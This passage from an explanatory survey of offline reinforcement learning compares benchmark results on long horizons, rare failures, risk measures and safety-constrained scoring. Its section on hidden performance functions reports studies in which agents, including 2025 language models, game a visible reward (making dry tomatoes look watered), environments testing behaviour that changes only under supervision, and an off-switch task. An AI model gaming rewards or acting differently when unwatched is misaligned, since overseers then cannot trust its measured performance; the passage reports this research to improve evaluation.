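| Giant, ant | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Giant, humanoid | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

Replacing the ant with the humanoid widened the gap between CRL and HIQL in the medium maze but narrowed it in the giant maze. In the medium maze, the two tie near the maximum score with the ant and differ by 29 points with the humanoid. In the giant maze, the gap falls from 49 points to 9.

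In the medium maze, CRL succeeds in 95% of episodes with the ant but only 29% with the point, even though the point is the simplest body. QRL performs best in both point mazes but in none of the others. Park and colleagues call the point mazes surprisingly hard and leave the reason as an open question.

None of these differences can be attributed to the number of variables alone. The longest task takes about 600 steps for the point, 1,000 for the ant and 3,000 for the humanoid, so dimension and horizon grow together. At the discount factor Park and colleagues used for the giant mazes, 0.995, a reward 1,000 steps away is discounted to 0.7% of its value and one 3,000 steps away to 0.00003%, leaving very little signal to distinguish a good first step from a bad one. The humanoid also has two to four times as much data as the ant, the point's data contain more noise, and a policy for the point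 does not have to learn to walk.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* offers some indirect evidence that the horizon itself matters. Ordinarily, the estimated value of a goal H steps away can depend on a chain of up to H earlier estimates, each with its own error. The paper's method, DCRL, repeatedly halves recorded routes and learns the short pieces first, which cuts the chain to about log₂ H estimates, or about 12 for H = 3,000. On the five hardest long-horizon OGBench tasks, it raised the best average score from 55 to 64 without removing any variables. DCRL also differs from earlier methods in other ways, so the shorter chain may not explain the whole gain.

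### The same task in numbers and in images

Replacing the ant's 29 numbers with a color image of 64 × 64 pixels raises the nominal dimension to 12,288. The effective dimension should hardly change, because the image shows the same ant in the same maze. Park and colleagues even colored the floor so that a policy could tell where it was. These are the success rates before and after the switch to images:

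| Task | Cloning | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 29 → 11 | 71 → 11 | 88 → 0 | 95 → 94 | 96 → 93 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 8 → 0 | 27 → 0 | 21 → 0 | 60 → 1 | 89 → 0 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | 2 → 0 | 95 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 12 → 73 |

In the ant maze, QRL and CRL score 7 points apart with state observations and much further apart with images. In the humanoid maze, all five methods tie when they use images. On the puzzle, switching to images makes HIQL the top method instead of GCIQL.

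Park and colleagues suspect that HIQL's gain on the puzzle comes from how it represents its subgoals, since they gave that part of the network an extra training signal only in the image tasks. The images can't have helped by adding information about the buttons, because the numbers already included it. Park and colleagues also trained on images for half as many updates, with a quarter as many examples in each, so the networks processed an eighth as many examples. The policies receive one image at a time, which doesn't show how fast a joint is moving, and Park and colleagues think that several consecutive images would help the humanoid.

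An image benchmark therefore mostly measures how well methods extract a usable state from pixels. This is the right test for a robot with a camera, but a poor one for a hospital whose measurements are already in a table.

### States that the data never showed

If generalization decides scores in large state spaces, errors should be concentrated in unfamiliar states. Park, Frans and colleagues tested this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) on six D4RL tasks: two ant mazes, the kitchen and three tasks with the robotic hand. They trained policies offline with IQL, then continued training them online, with eight seeds per task. During training, they measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's in states from the training data, in states from held-out data from the same source, and in states the policy reached when it ran.

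On many of the tasks, the error in the states the policy reached fell during online training as scores rose, while the other two errors stayed flat. The error in the states the policy reached was also the best predictor of performance. Apparently, offline training had done about as well as it could on familiar states, and the policy still had to learn how to act in unfamiliar ones. The measure is imperfect, because an action can differ from the expert's and work just as well.

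The same paper shows that two methods can perform very differently even with the same value estimates. In one experiment, Park, Frans and colleagues turned IQL's estimates into a policy in two ways. On a walker with exploratory data, AWR, the weighted form of cloning, averaged 99. A method that moves each action toward higher Q, with a penalty for straying from the data, averaged 191. This second method roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. It can go somewhat beyond the actions in the data, whereas AWR can only blend them.

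*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) deliberately tests policies in unfamiliar states, whereas D4RL's policies drift into them. It uses Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with levels generated by a program. The policies learned from a million transitions recorded on 200 levels and were tested on levels that were not in the data.

Mediratta and colleagues found that behavior cloning outperformed BCQ, CQL, IQL and two sequence models when the training data covered many levels, both with expert data and with an equal mixture of expert and mediocre play. When they trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, offline RL matched or beat cloning on most games, as it usually does. The images were the same size in both experiments, so the nominal dimension of the state space can't explain the reversal. The variety of levels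 is the likelier cause, although the single-level datasets also contained far more play per level.

Generalization explains only part of cloning's lead. Cloning was also ahead on the 200 training levels, and with the mixed data the drop from training levels to new ones was similar for all methods on average. The offline RL algorithms seem to have had trouble fitting such varied data. With expert data, the two sequence models generalized worse than cloning, nearly matching it on the training levels but falling well behind on new ones. Adding training levels still improved every method's scores on new levels, while adding transitions from the same levels did not.

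Benchmark builders can therefore compare how policies generalize more directly by holding out levels or starting states for the test than by adding state variables. Holding them out leaves the task, sensors and horizon unchanged, so a change in the ranking is easier to interpret.

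## How can a test reveal delayed, rare or hidden failures?

Suppose that each step of an episode pays a reward of 1. Policy A starts with a risky action that, with probability 0.2, makes the episode end after 60 steps. Policy B avoids the risk and never fails. B is clearly better, but some tests would hardly tell the two apart:

| Test | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, average return | 50 | 50 |
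| 100 steps, average return | 92 | 100 |
| 100 steps, average return with γ = 0.9 | 9.996 | 10.000 |
| 100 steps, average of the worst fifth of episodes | 60 | 100 |

Running more 50-step episodes cannot separate the policies, because every failure happens after step 50. With 100-step episodes, A averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92.

A discount factor of 0.9 makes the longer test nearly useless again. A reward that arrives after 60 steps is multiplied by 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002, so losing the last 40 rewards barely lowers A's average return. The two policies' averages differ by about 0.004 out of 10. In practice, other randomness always makes returns vary too, which makes such a small gap hard to detect. If that randomness gave both policies' returns a standard deviation of 1% of the maximum, the undiscounted test would need about 32 episodes per policy and the discounted test more than 12,000.

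Discounting can also hide delayed failures during training. A learner with γ = 0.9 would choose the risky action if it gave just 0.01 more reward on the first step. D4RL's locomotion scores are undiscounted sums of rewards, so they can at least reveal a failure that discounting hid during training.

The last row of the table shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share of episodes. The result depends on the size of that share. Over the worst half of its episodes, A would average 84 instead of 60, because that half includes successes as well as failures.

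### Values that have to travel a long way

Longer episodes test the learning algorithm as well as the policy, because information about the goal has to pass back through more steps. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would fix failures on long tasks. They used four of the hardest OGBench tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two of the larger button puzzles, and steering the humanoid through the giant maze. For each task they generated up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual number.

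The test also removed other difficulties by giving the policies exact measurements instead of images and leaving out goals that might require behavior unlike the data. Even so, four standard methods struggled: a modern form of cloning, IQL, CRL and a version of SAC that stays close to the recorded actions. None solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the eight-cube task. Scores often leveled off far below 100%, and networks with up to 35 times as many parameters did not fix the problem.

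A score of zero after training on a million transitions could mean that the dataset is too small, but this is much less likely with a billion. The same methods solved versions of the task with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, which suggests that the scripts' behavior is varied enough to learn from.

Park and colleagues used a small artificial task, a "combination lock", to help isolate the cause. The lock is a row of states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent one state forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared two versions of deep Q-learning, one that updates values over a single step and one that updates them over 64 steps. On a lock with 4,096 states, a value passes through about 4,000 estimates in the first version and about 64 in the second.

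As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version's success rate fell faster than the other version's. The data covered the whole lock, so missing data can't explain the difference. The two versions fit their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. A low training error is therefore no evidence that a policy will do well on a long task. A more informative test is to run each algorithm at several task lengths and compare how quickly the scores fall.

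The results on the large tasks are similar. Updating over several steps improved scores on many of them, and so did splitting the policy into one part that picks subgoals and another that reaches them. Only a method that did both, which Park and colleagues call double SHARSA, achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks, and it did not master them all. Scores on the eight-cube task did not separate the four standard methods from one another, but they did separate those methods from some that shorten the horizon.

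### States with no way back

A failure can become certain long before it happens. In the opening example, the first action decides the outcome, but a test must run for 60 steps to reveal it. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a dead-end as a state that leads to a bad outcome whatever actions follow. In their toy problem, an agent in a dead-end can wander for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate".

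One way to find dead-ends is to change the reward so that reaching a bad ending earns −1 and everything else earns 0, with no discount. Q_D(s, a) is then the best achievable value after taking action a in state s, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending after that action. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every action.

Testers could use this to shorten a test. If the state after policy A's first action already shows whether the gamble has failed, the episodes in which it failed have a value of −1 from then on. A tester who knew these values could stop after 50 steps, average the values of the states reached by then, and estimate a failure probability of 20% for A and 0% for B.

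Fatemi and colleagues also derive a safety rule that a policy should choose an action with probability at most 1 + Q_D(s, a). If a treatment leads to a dead-end 80% of the time, the policy should choose it at most 20% of the time. The rule is lenient for moderate risks. A policy could take A's risky action in 80% of episodes, even though a safe alternative exists, so the rule is more useful for rejecting policies than for ranking them.

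They then trained networks to estimate such values from the hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. As a check, they also estimated a second set of values for the chance of reaching recovery. The networks raised a red flag when the estimates fell below a threshold. A day before death, the networks flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

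These results show that the flags predict death, but not that death was unavoidable, because nobody could try the other treatments on the same patient. The networks also learned entirely from records, and Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the networks probably extrapolated beyond that data. In a simulator that consists of known probability tables, such as ICU-Sepsis, a researcher could calculate the values exactly.

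### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails with probability p, it gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which a clean record still has a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes 100 test episodes without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3%, or one failure in 34 episodes. A two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 3.6%. For a larger number of episodes n, the one-sided limit is close to 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

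Two policies with different failure rates can both complete a test without failing. If one fails in 1% of episodes and the other in 0.1%, there is a 33% chance that neither will fail in 100 episodes each. Detecting this tenfold difference with 80% power takes about 1,060 episodes per policy.

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are much rarer than this. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that had learned online to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after just under 300,000 training episodes. Finding one fall with random starting positions would take 77 hours on average.

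Their alternative is to search for failures on purpose:

1. During training, record every starting condition and whether the agent failed. Early versions of the agent fail often, so there are plenty of examples.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random, but run the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. Repeat until it fails.

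The search needed a median of 33 episodes to make the humanoid fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing, and 5 to make the car crash, compared with 1,000. With the 70 minutes of predictor training included, the humanoid search was 61 times faster than random testing.

Finding a failure shows that a policy can fail, but choosing between policies usually requires knowing how often each one fails. The same predictor can help estimate that rate if the calculation corrects for testing some starting conditions more often than they normally occur. Suppose that 1% of a car's starting conditions are icy and the tester makes half of 200 test episodes icy. Each icy failure is then weighted by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If 10 icy episodes end in a crash and no dry ones do, the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.02 / 200, or 0.1%. At that rate, ordinary random testing would produce only one crash per thousand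 episodes on average.

With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. In a comparison of 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training, 36 never fell during the random test, so it could not rank those 36. The corrected estimates found weak agents quickly and led to choosing an agent more than three times as reliable.

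The method assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same way as earlier versions. If training replaced an old weakness with a new one, the predictor would direct the search to the wrong places. A simpler approach, replaying starts that had caused failures during training, found no failures in one of the humanoid agents, presumably because it had learned to handle those starts. In offline RL, nobody runs the policy during training, so a researcher would first have to run earlier checkpoints or weaker policies in the simulator to collect failures.

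### The worst tenth of episodes

Risk can also be part of the task itself. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) introduces two navigation tasks in which the direct route to the goal crosses a risky region. Crossing it usually brings no extra penalty but occasionally brings a large one. The training data came from an agent that optimized only for average return.

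Their algorithm, CODAC, learns the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average, with pessimism about poorly covered actions. One version (CODAC-C) maximizes the average of the worst tenth, and the other (CODAC-N) maximizes the ordinary average. ORAAC is an earlier risk-averse algorithm that stays close to the recorded behavior. For the simpler robot, a moving point, the results over 100 test episodes and five seeds were:

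| Algorithm | Median | Mean | Worst tenth | Steps in the risky region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC-N | −4.05 | −8.60 | −51.96 | 108.3 |
| CQL | −4.18 | −7.51 | −43.44 | 93.4 |
| ORAAC | −4.55 | −10.67 | −64.12 | 138.7 |
| CODAC-C | −4.89 | −6.05 | −14.73 | 0 |

CODAC-C has the worst median because its detour takes longer, but it has by far the best tail. The four algorithms rank in the same order by mean as by tail, but the gaps between their means are much smaller. CODAC-C leads CQL by 1.5 points on the mean and by 29 on the worst tenth.

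For the four-legged ant, CODAC-N has the better mean (−432.7 against −456.0), but CODAC-C does better in the worst tenth of runs (−686.6 against −847.1). Someone choosing between the two has to decide how much average speed to give up for fewer very bad runs.

Tail measures also have drawbacks. The worst tenth of 100 episodes is only ten episodes, so its average is much noisier than the overall mean. Optimizing the tail can also destabilize training. On medium walker data with random penalties for robot damage, CODAC-C had a worse tail than CODAC-N, and ordinary CQL had the best tail. Ma and colleagues suspect that the mean and the tail are highly correlated across that group of tasks. If so, the tail adds little to a comparison.

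The spread of returns within a dataset can also expose weaknesses. Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, point out that two actions with the same expected value can differ greatly in reliability. On the large ant maze, they compared two algorithms that update values over several steps, one with a flexible policy that can reproduce many kinds of recorded behavior and one with a simpler policy. Switching from data with consistent returns to data with highly variable returns hurt the flexible policy much more than the simpler one. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so variance may not fully explain the result.

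A test can also measure the tail across trained policies instead of episodes. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored each algorithm by the 10th percentile of performance among policies from late in training, pooled over ten seeds. They argue that a person without a simulator can't pick out the good policies and should know how poorly an unlucky choice might perform.

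By this measure, the algorithm BRAC came first of five on a simulated swimmer and second on the hopper. It did badly on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator with delayed rewards and complicated noise. On one dataset it scored −158.2, while BCQ scored −62.7. Swazinna and colleagues suspect that BRAC's model of the behavior policy did not suit the way they had mixed random actions into the data, so delay and noise may not explain the poor results.

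### Luck that looks like skill

Most of D4RL's robots move deterministically, so the same actions from the same state always have the same result. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) argue that such benchmarks conceal a basic flaw in Decision Transformer and similar methods, which imitate actions that accompanied a high return in the data, whether or not those actions caused it.

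The simplest example has one decision and three actions. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half of the time but averages −2.5, which implies a reward of −6 the rest of the time. The third is a worse gamble. The behavior policy chose each action equally often.

A user who wants a return of 1 asks the policy for exactly that. Among recorded episodes that returned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third won the gamble, and the policy copies those proportions. Its average return is then

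2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data can't help, because the proportions in the data are already correct. The error comes from imitating a lucky win as if the gamble reliably produced it. If the gamble always gave a reward of 1, imitating it would be harmless, so a deterministic test never exposes the error.

Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 on this task, while CQL reached the maximum of 1. On a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and CQL 0.70. Training Decision Transformer on all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve its score. A corrected method scored 0.81 by conditioning on the average return of groups of similar episodes, so that luck largely cancels out.

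Results on the third task, Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, are harder to interpret because Paster and colleagues give Decision Transformer's best result as 0.8 in their table but as at most 0.2 in their text. CQL scored 0.61, so which method did better depends on which figure is correct.

Benchmark builders can expose hidden failures by including tasks in which the same action can turn out well or badly. OGBench's teleport maze is designed for this, and HIQL loses its lead there.

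### Methods that depended on an error

Some algorithms do well on a benchmark only because one of their components is inaccurate. Model-based offline RL learns a model of the environment's dynamics from the data, then trains a policy on episodes simulated with that model. Since the model's errors accumulate, these methods usually simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states. Many also penalize the policy for going where the model is uncertain.

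If model errors were the only problem, a perfect model should give the best results. Sims, Lu and colleagues, in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned dynamics with those of the simulator itself. They compared MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, with their own method, RAVL. These are normalized D4RL scores:

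| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The cause is a gap in the simulated data. Suppose each simulation lasts five steps and the policy can reach a certain state only on the fifth. The simulation stops there, so the policy never tries an action from that state and no update corrects the state's estimated value. But the update for the fourth step still uses that estimate. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for that state, just as it would favor an overvalued action outside the data's support.

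With a learned model, the uncertainty penalty had kept policies away from edge-of-reach states by accident, because the model tends to be uncertain far from the data. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears. In a small test environment, learning succeeded when Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4% of the states over training. RAVL instead trains several value estimates and uses the lowest, which discourages the policy from relying on states where the estimates disagree.

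On the walker's medium-expert data, the two methods score 0.3 points apart in the standard test and 96 points apart with the true dynamics. This is an extreme test, since nobody working only from records has a perfect model, and MOBILE might do better with settings chosen for one. It still shows that MOBILE's high scores depended on model errors that better models would remove. A test on the half-cheetah alone could easily have missed this, because MOBILE's score changed by +1%, −3% and −22% on its three datasets.

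### What the reward leaves out

A policy can earn the full reward while doing something its designers never wanted. A test that uses the reward as its score can't penalize this behavior and may even favor it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) therefore gives each of its small environments two scoring functions. The agent learns from a reward function, while a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want.

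In one environment, the agent has to reach a goal with a box in its way. The reward is 50 for arriving, minus 1 per step. The shortest route pushes the box where it can't be retrieved, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The performance function subtracts 5 from this reward if the box is stuck against a wall and 10 if it is in a corner. If the detour takes two extra steps, the policy that takes it earns 2 less in reward but scores 8 higher in performance than a policy that leaves the box in a corner. Ranking by reward would pick the wrong policy, and running more episodes would only increase confidence in that ranking.

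Another environment tests whether an agent behaves differently when a supervisor is present. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, and only then does it lose reward for taking a shortcut across a forbidden tile. A policy that avoids the tile only under supervision would pass a test in which the supervisor is always present.

Leike and colleagues tried two online learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden performance functions. Judging an agent by something it could not observe can reasonably be called unfair when comparing algorithms, which can only work with the information they receive. That objection carries less weight when choosing a policy, because a box that can't be retrieved is a problem for its owner whether or not the policy could have known.

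Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and tested four language models released in 2025. The prompts contained the grid and the available actions but no description of the goal or the reward. In one environment, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also earn reward by making dry tomatoes look watered:

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
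|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The two rankings are exactly reversed (Kendall's tau = −1). The first three hidden scores are close together, so only the last model's lead is clear. All four hidden scores are far below the maximum of about 15.

When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between reward and performance widened. Neither these models nor the 2017 agents learned offline, but an offline dataset can contain the same mismatch. If the behavior policy exploited a flawed reward, the recorded rewards make its behavior look successful.

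An agent can get a good hidden score for the wrong reason. In a third environment, a tile on the way to the goal may switch the agent off, and a button disables the off switch. A safe agent should leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on hidden performance, about the maximum, by walking straight onto the tile, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it would accept being switched off in a situation it understood.

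Low scores can also be ambiguous. On a racing task, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 once the prompt included an instruction to complete laps. Much of the apparent reward exploitation had therefore resulted from missing information about the task.

A hidden performance function also covers only what its author thought of. Leike and colleagues wrote a separate function for each environment and regard a general version as an open research problem. The function for the box subtracts points only for a stuck box, not for other kinds of damage. When designers can list the unsafe events in advance, they can instead show the learner a cost for each and limit the total, but the list also covers only what they thought of.

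Searching harder doesn't remove this limit. The search for falls varied the humanoid's starting position but not the floor, so it could not have revealed that an agent slips on ice. If policy A's risky action ended the episode after 150 steps instead of 60, both policies would get a perfect score on the 100-step test.

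## How are policies with safety limits compared?

Once designers have put a cost on each unsafe event, every policy has two scores, its total reward and its total cost, and a comparison needs a rule for combining them. The usual rule treats cost as a budget. If R is the summed reward of an episode, C its summed cost and κ the cost limit, the problem is to

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

Only the average cost has to stay within the limit. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the limit is 10, a policy may take ten unsafe steps in every episode.

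A stricter version demands that no visited state be unsafe. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that a policy must then also avoid dead-ends that are still safe, such as the state of a robot moving too fast to stop before an obstacle. They call such states infeasible. Formally, let h(s) be positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. The value of a state is then

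V(s) = min over policies of the largest h(s′) among s and all later states s′

and the state is feasible if V(s) ≤ 0. Under a cost limit, many safe steps can make up for a few unsafe ones. Here a single unsafe step is enough to fail.

### How DSRL scores a policy

Most comparisons of offline policies with safety limits use DSRL, whose 38 tasks come from three simulators:

| Simulator | Tasks | What incurs a cost |
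|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 16 navigation tasks for a point or a car (goals, buttons, pushing, circling) and 5 running or swimming robots | Hazards and boundaries; for the 5 robots, speeding |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 tasks in which a ball, car, drone or ant runs or circles | Leaving a safe region or speeding |
| MetaDrive | 9 driving tasks, with three kinds of road and three traffic densities | Collisions, leaving the road, speeding |

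To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained online safe-learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, so the records contain both careful and reckless behavior. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a scripted driver. They then plotted every episode by total reward and total cost and removed some from the crowded regions, which left more than 75,000 episodes.

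Normalized reward rescales a policy's return so that the lowest return recorded for the task becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The highest return may come from an episode that exceeded the cost limit, so it can be impossible for any safe policy to score 1. Normalized cost is the policy's average cost C divided by the limit κ. A policy counts as safe if its normalized cost is at most 1, and the best policy is the safe one with the highest reward.

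Liu and colleagues tested each algorithm at cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. With three seeds per limit and 20 episodes per seed, each published score is an average over 180 episodes. Averaging over limits can hide a failure at the strictest one. For example, an algorithm whose policies always had a cost of 15 would have normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.875, so the algorithm would pass even though it exceeds the limit of 10.

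The table below gives average normalized reward and cost for five of the seven methods tested. Safe cloning imitates only the episodes that stayed within the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a Decision Transformer that also receives a cost target. BCQ-Lag adds a cost penalty to BCQ and adjusts it during training, and CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe.

| Method | Tasks passed (of 38) | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet | MetaDrive |
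|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 7 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| Safe cloning | 31 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues consider CDT the most balanced method. It earned more reward than safe cloning on 15 of the 18 tasks that both passed. But they also rank safety above reward, and by that standard safe cloning did better, passing ten more tasks than CDT. The scoring rule determines a winner on each task, but not how to weigh a failed task against a higher reward on another.

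Luck may partly explain safe cloning's results. In the goal, button and pushing tasks, the layout changes at random between episodes, and sometimes the way to the goal is clear. An episode can therefore be free of cost because of where the robot started, and a policy that imitates it may learn nothing about avoiding hazards.

### When the rule separates policies

The rule works best when some policies pass, others fail, and they differ clearly in both reward and cost. All seven methods passed on two pushing tasks, so only reward could rank them. None passed on four other tasks: one button task, both car circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, and the ball's running task. Ranking these failures by cost might put a policy that does nothing first, because a policy can have low cost and still earn very little reward. CPQ, for example, passed all nine driving tasks but earned less reward than the worst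 recorded episode.

The sharp cut-off at a cost of 1 also exaggerates small differences. On the harder circle task for the point agent, safe cloning passed with a cost of 0.99 and a reward of 0.48, while CDT failed with a cost of 1.05 despite its higher reward of 0.64.

Some differences between policies appear only under a tight safety limit. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) repeated the eight Bullet tasks with a limit of 5. Safe cloning passed only one task, down from six under Liu and colleagues' limits, while CPQ rose from four to five, reversing the ranking of the two methods. A low limit leaves safe cloning with fewer episodes to imitate, and even small imitation errors can push it over the limit.

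Chemingui and colleagues' own method, O3SRL, was the only one of nine to pass all eight tasks. It turns the constrained problem into ordinary offline RL by putting a price λ on cost:

new reward = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ)

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 5, the term (1 − γ)κ is 0.05. At λ = 2, a step with a cost of 1 loses 1.9 in reward, while a step without cost gains 0.1. If λ is too low, the policy incurs too much cost, and if it is too high, the policy becomes overly cautious. O3SRL chooses among five values of λ between 0 and 5 and revises the choice every ten training updates. It favors the value at which the current policy scores worst, which is high if the policy exceeds the cost limit and zero if it stays within it.

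Two strong competitors, CAPS and FISOR, each passed six tasks. CAPS switches between several trained policies depending on the limit, while FISOR tries to keep the policy in feasible states. On the ball's circle task, where all three methods passed, O3SRL earned a reward of 0.62, while the other two earned 0.33 and 0.32. Under the tight limit, O3SRL differed from safe cloning in cost, and from CAPS and FISOR partly in reward.

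Changing the data can also make a task better at separating policies. Liu and colleagues supply a filter that removes the low-cost episodes with the highest rewards. Most of the remaining high-reward episodes have high costs, which can lead an algorithm to learn risky behavior. On the Bullet tasks, this filter usually raised both reward and cost. Another filter relabels up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward. In Safety-Gymnasium, it sharply reduced CPQ's reward and raised its cost.

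### Ordinary algorithms on filtered data

An algorithm may not need cost information if the unsafe data is removed before training. Li and colleagues deleted every step with a cost from the Safety-Gymnasium data and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, relying on the survival instinct to keep the policies among safe steps. The resulting policies performed comparably to those from the best specialized method for each task, although the specialized methods used all the data and were given the cost limit.

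The circle tasks were the exception, with the two algorithms incurring high costs and the specialized methods struggling too. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary and suspect that these datasets make it hard to learn a safe policy.

On the other tasks, algorithms built to trade reward against a cost budget had no clear advantage over deleting the unsafe steps. These tasks may require little trade-off between reward and cost, or the specialized algorithms of 2023 may have been weak. Plain cloning of all the data passed all four pushing tasks, which supports the first explanation for those tasks. On the four circle tasks, plain cloning earned rewards of 0.66 to 0.79 but incurred costs of 4.0 to 6.4 times the limit. The behavior that earns the most reward there is unsafe, so a policy has to give up reward to stay within the limit.

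Even for the circle tasks, a result means little without the name of the simulator. The tasks are defined almost identically in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet, but CDT's normalized cost for the car was 1.73 on the easier Safety-Gymnasium version and 0.95 on the Bullet one, even though the limits were looser in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to longer episodes and shorter simulation steps.

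Xue and colleagues got much less encouraging results after removing the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, none of them circle tasks. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10. Six existing methods, including cloning, each produced safe policies on between zero and three tasks. FISOR produced none and had an average cost of 107.

FISOR and similar methods learn from unsafe examples where the danger lies. Without such examples, every recorded state looks equally safe, including states just before a collision, and the policy pursues reward through them. Xue and colleagues' remedy, PROCO, makes up the missing examples:

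1. A language model receives a written description of the safety rule and writes a cost function that is deliberately too strict.
2. PROCO checks this function against up to 100 real unsafe steps and against the safe data, and asks for a new version if it misses danger or flags too much.
3. A model of the dynamics, learned from the data, simulates short continuations of recorded episodes. PROCO keeps those that end in a violation.
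4. An existing method uses the simulated violations to learn which states are infeasible, then trains a policy on the recorded data.

| Base method | Tasks passed (of 17) | Passed with PROCO | Average reward | With PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The added safety reduced the reward by at least half. A policy that earns 0.11 may be safe mainly because it attempts little, so comparisons should report the reward alongside the number of tasks passed.

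These results don't refute Li and colleagues' findings, because Xue and colleagues did not test ATAC or PSPI, whose survival instinct needs no danger labels. Running ATAC and PSPI on the same 17 filtered datasets would show whether pessimism alone is enough.

### The latest comparisons

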